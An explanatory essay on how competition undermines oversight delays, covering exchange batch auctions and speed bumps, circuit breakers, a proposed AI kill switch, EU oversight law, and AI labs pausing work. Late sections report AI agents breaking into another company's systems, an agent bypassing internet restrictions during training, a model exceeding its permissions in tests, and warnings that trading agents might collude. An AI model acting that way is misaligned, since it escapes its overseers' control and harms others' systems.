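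Cramton and colleagues argue that faster trading will not end the race by itself. They studied a futures contract and a fund that both tracked the S&P 500. When the two prices briefly moved apart, fast traders could make a nearly certain profit, and they spent heavily on speed to get it first. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity shortened from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit on each one hardly changed.

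A tenth of a second is too short for the analyst to review anything. If her review takes time t, auctions are held every T, and news arrives at random, she finishes before the next auction with probability 1 − t/T, provided T is longer than t. With hourly auctions, a ten-minute review would finish in time five times out of six, but an hour is 36,000 times as long as the interval that Cramton and colleagues suggest. Some batches are even longer. A typical mutual fund prices its shares once a day, so an investor who orders at ten in the morning gets the same price as one who orders at three. Daily pricing suits people saving for retirement better than it suits a dealer who has just bought shares and needs to sell them.

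### What happened on exchanges that added a delay

The American exchange IEX sends incoming orders through 38 miles of coiled optical fibre, which delays them by 350 microseconds. Traders still race to be first, because every order waits equally long and a trader who enters the coil five microseconds ahead of a rival also leaves it five microseconds ahead. The delay protects investors who ask IEX to keep their orders in line with prices on other exchanges. IEX updates those orders without sending the change through the coil, so it can usually reprice them before a fast trader can trade at the old price.

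The Canadian exchange Alpha tried an unequal delay in 2015. It held most orders for one to three milliseconds but exempted those that could only add new offers, which gave some dealers time to withdraw an outdated price. *The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that dealers on Alpha benefited while trading costs across the Canadian market rose. A delay on one exchange can thus harm its competitors, because dealers on Alpha could see trades on other exchanges and withdraw in time, leaving dealers elsewhere to take more of the losing trades.

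Experience with batch auctions is harder to interpret. Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches every few seconds until March 2020, when it switched to continuous trading. In Europe, the exchange operator Cboe runs auctions lasting up to a tenth of a second alongside its continuous market, and traders choose between them. Neither case shows what would happen if every exchange had to use batches.

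Stock exchanges have a reason not to remove the advantage of speed voluntarily. In a talk summarised in a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, Eric Budish said that modern exchanges earn more from data and speed than from trading fees, and that this affects their willingness to change how markets work. An exchange that made speed worthless would lose customers for its fastest connections.

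### Halts long enough for a person

Circuit breakers last much longer. If the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below its previous close, American exchanges normally stop trading in all shares for 15 minutes. They do the same at 13 per cent and close for the day at 20 per cent. Fifteen minutes is long enough for the analyst to finish her review, and no rival can sell on those exchanges while she reads. Circuit breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020.

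But a market has to fall a long way before she gets those minutes. The fall of just over 4 per cent that Citigroup set off in 2022 would not have reached the first American threshold, and the flash crash of 2010 stopped just short of the 10 per cent threshold then in force. Individual shares have narrower limits. An American exchange pauses trading in a large company for five minutes if its price stays for 15 seconds at the edge of a band, usually 5 per cent either side of its recent average. The predicted 4 per cent fall in the manufacturer's shares might not trigger even that pause.

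Halts can also encourage the selling they are meant to calm. In January 2016 China introduced a 15-minute halt when an index of large companies moved by 5 per cent, and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. On 7 January the index fell 5 per cent soon after the market opened, and reached 7 per cent within minutes of trading resuming. Investors who feared being unable to sell later had a reason to sell quickly, although they also had bad economic news to react to. The authorities suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

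The Bank of England is considering a market-wide kill switch for AI, which Breeden raised in her June speech. It would limit or stop trading "if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, described the speech as a possible change of approach after the Bank had for years called its existing rules sufficient. Members of Parliament had criticised the earlier position as "wait-and-see", according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. In September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

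The Bank of England has not yet settled on such a rule. Its Financial Policy Committee met on 19 November and concluded that use of AI agents in the most important parts of the financial system still seemed limited. The *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) adds that, as agents become faster and more independent, authorities would need to assess whether safeguards for the whole system are adequate, and firms would have to change how they involve humans.

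A switch would need a trigger that can distinguish a fault from bad news. Suppose ten AIs all start selling the manufacturer's shares. If the company has lost its largest customer, they are right to sell and a halt only delays the fall. If all ten have confused it with another company, a halt might give people time to notice. The price looks the same in both cases for the first few minutes.

Whoever operates the switch must also know which orders come from AI. This can be unclear, because a language model may only supply a signal that a conventional program acts on, and a person may have approved the result. The Bank's committee wants to be able to trace which consumer agent acted, for whom and with what permissions. No one could selectively stop trading agents without similar records.

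Stopping only the AIs would remove buyers along with sellers. Suppose AI systems account for 60 per cent of the eight million shares of the manufacturer traded each day. Without them, only 3.2 million would trade. By the square-root rule, a sale of two million shares would then lower the average price by 1.58 per cent instead of 1 per cent and cost the seller an extra $580,000. Stopping everyone avoids this, but it can leave a dealer holding shares whose risk it was about to offset with another trade. Someone must also decide when to restart trading, and a switch that can close a whole market is an obvious target for hackers.

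Some dangers would not trigger a switch that responds to falling prices. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* that Jonathan Hall of the Financial Policy Committee has warned that trading agents might collude. Agents that quietly kept prices high would not cause a crash. The economist Markus Brunnermeier mentions both circuit breakers and dividing markets into segments as possible answers. If one segment were a separate market for AI traders, people could trade at their own pace, but they could no longer sell to AIs.

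### What European law asks of the overseer

Laws can require human oversight directly, without imposing a fixed delay. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people need to understand the system's output and limits, watch for signs of failure, and be able to override or stop it. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

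These duties apply to uses on the Act's high-risk list and to AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. The list covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, border control and the courts. In finance, it includes judging whether a person is creditworthy and pricing life or health insurance. Trading is not on the list, so Article 14 does not apply to the trading firm or its rival when they sell shares.

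A law known as the Digital Omnibus also delayed these duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the deadline for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the deadline for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even where Article 14 applies, it will not make competitors equally slow. Suppose two banks use AI to decide on loans. One has an officer read every application, while the other has one trained officer watch thousands of decisions and step in when something looks wrong. Both arrangements might comply, because Article 14 does not generally require approval of each decision. The second bank can answer customers sooner and spend less on wages.

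An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer to requiring human involvement. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has serious effects on them. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as the automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. A lender therefore does not necessarily avoid the rule by having an employee sign whatever the computer recommends.

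### Whether the law can demand a check that people cannot do

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, thinks many of these laws do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot carry out the oversight the policies require. They cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and explanations do little to help.

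His second argument is that ineffective oversight can be worse than none. A public agency may adopt a faulty algorithm because a human overseer seems to make it safe. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the employee who approved the decision. Without the promise of oversight, officials might have had to show that the algorithm was good enough to use.

The experiments on explanations give Green's argument some support, because reviewers missed many of the AI's errors. But reviewers did better when they could verify an answer than when they had to judge a forecast, so a law might reasonably require review of loan documents but not of price predictions.

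Defenders of compulsory oversight can also reply that an employee overseeing a profitable system has little power to slow it without legal backing. The AI Act at least gives her a claim to training and authority. Requiring an overseer also gives people who are refused a loan someone to appeal to. But neither benefit proves that the overseer catches errors, and an employer could satisfy much of the law on paper with a training course and a stop button.

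Green would require a public body to justify using an algorithm and to produce evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification and evidence before the system went into use. For a private firm, the evidence could come from errors planted among the decisions its reviewers check. If a regulator required every bank's reviewers to catch, say, 60 per cent of these errors, a bank could no longer comply cheaply by employing someone to approve everything. Such a test would put competitors on more equal terms than simply requiring a human in the loop would. No regulator appears to have tried it on AI decisions.

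### AI companies that stopped while others continued

Companies that build AI face the same problem as the trading firm, with much more at stake. Each can stop to check whether a new model is safe, but its rivals may keep training theirs.

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The reasoning is that a pause by one company achieves little if an equally capable and less careful rival takes its place. But at most one company can be far ahead of all the others. If every company adopted the same condition, none of them would have a reason to pause in a close race, when the pressure on safety is greatest.

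OpenAI did stop some of its work later that year, after its agents broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in July. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), its largest planned training run of that kind stayed on hold until 28 August. It began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

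A longer interruption followed on 20 September, when an agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that OpenAI said it would pause all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, as well as tool use by the finished models. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions in internal tests, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

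These pauses show that a leading company can hold back a product without waiting for its rivals to agree. OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to pause, since it had caused the accidents and would take much of the blame for another. The two-firm game gives a firm the same incentive when enough of the loss falls on the firm that skips the check. The pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would respond to dangers that it has not yet experienced or that would mainly harm others.

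It is also hard to tell how much OpenAI gave up. In his podcast episode *Is an AI Bubble Bursting?*, Liron Shapira discussed with the writer Robert Wright whether the pause was only public relations. To settle the question, outsiders would need to know what OpenAI would otherwise have trained, and when. Google kept going, announcing Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September and Gemini 4 Carbon two weeks later.

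Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for restraint across the industry in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress within the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A company can accept evaluators even if its rivals don't, because they need not slow it much, but a company that slows down alone puts itself at a disadvantage. Companies that agreed to slow down together might break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce.

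Governments could make such an agreement lawful and binding, but so far they have done neither. At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, NDTV Profit reported in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), and President Trump said the same week that America would not be "putting on brakes". China rejected Amodei's call, according to a Rest of World report listed in the notes to Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*. In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which could build some trust but does not limit anyone's training.

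### Rivals abroad, evasion and weak enforcement

A trading rule can reach foreign competitors if the exchange applies it. A firm in Singapore that wants to trade in London has to send its order through the London exchange, which can hold everyone's orders for the same auction. The firm can avoid the delay only by trading somewhere else, so the rule works best for shares that nearly everyone trades in one place. AI development has no equivalent of the exchange. A company can train a model in another country, and anyone who has downloaded a model can run it without asking the developer. The Financial Policy Committee noted that users can more easily disable or remove the safeguards on such models.

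Some firms break a common delay while appearing to respect it. In 2003 New York's attorney general accused a hedge fund, Canary Capital, of buying mutual funds at the day's price after the four o'clock deadline. Canary could trade on evening news at a price set before the news came out, at the expense of the funds' other investors. The deadline treated investors equally only as long as someone checked when orders were placed.

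A requirement for human review is easier to evade because a single click can serve as evidence of compliance. Involving a person can even exempt a firm from a rule, as it can under New York City's Local Law 144. Since 2023 the law has required employers to publish an independent bias audit if they use certain automated tools to hire people. It applies only where a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide whether theirs does. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, and some may have concluded that their recruiters still made the decisions. The researchers therefore could not tell which employers were breaking the law, and job applicants would find it just as hard.

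Fines do little if breaches are this hard to detect. The AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking its high-risk duties. For a bank with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million. If regulators have a one in ten chance of discovering that the bank's reviewers approve everything, the expected fine is at most €3 million. If proper review costs €5 million a year and regulators would punish only one year's breach, the bank saves money by pretending to review, and a competitor that reviews properly is again slower and has higher costs.
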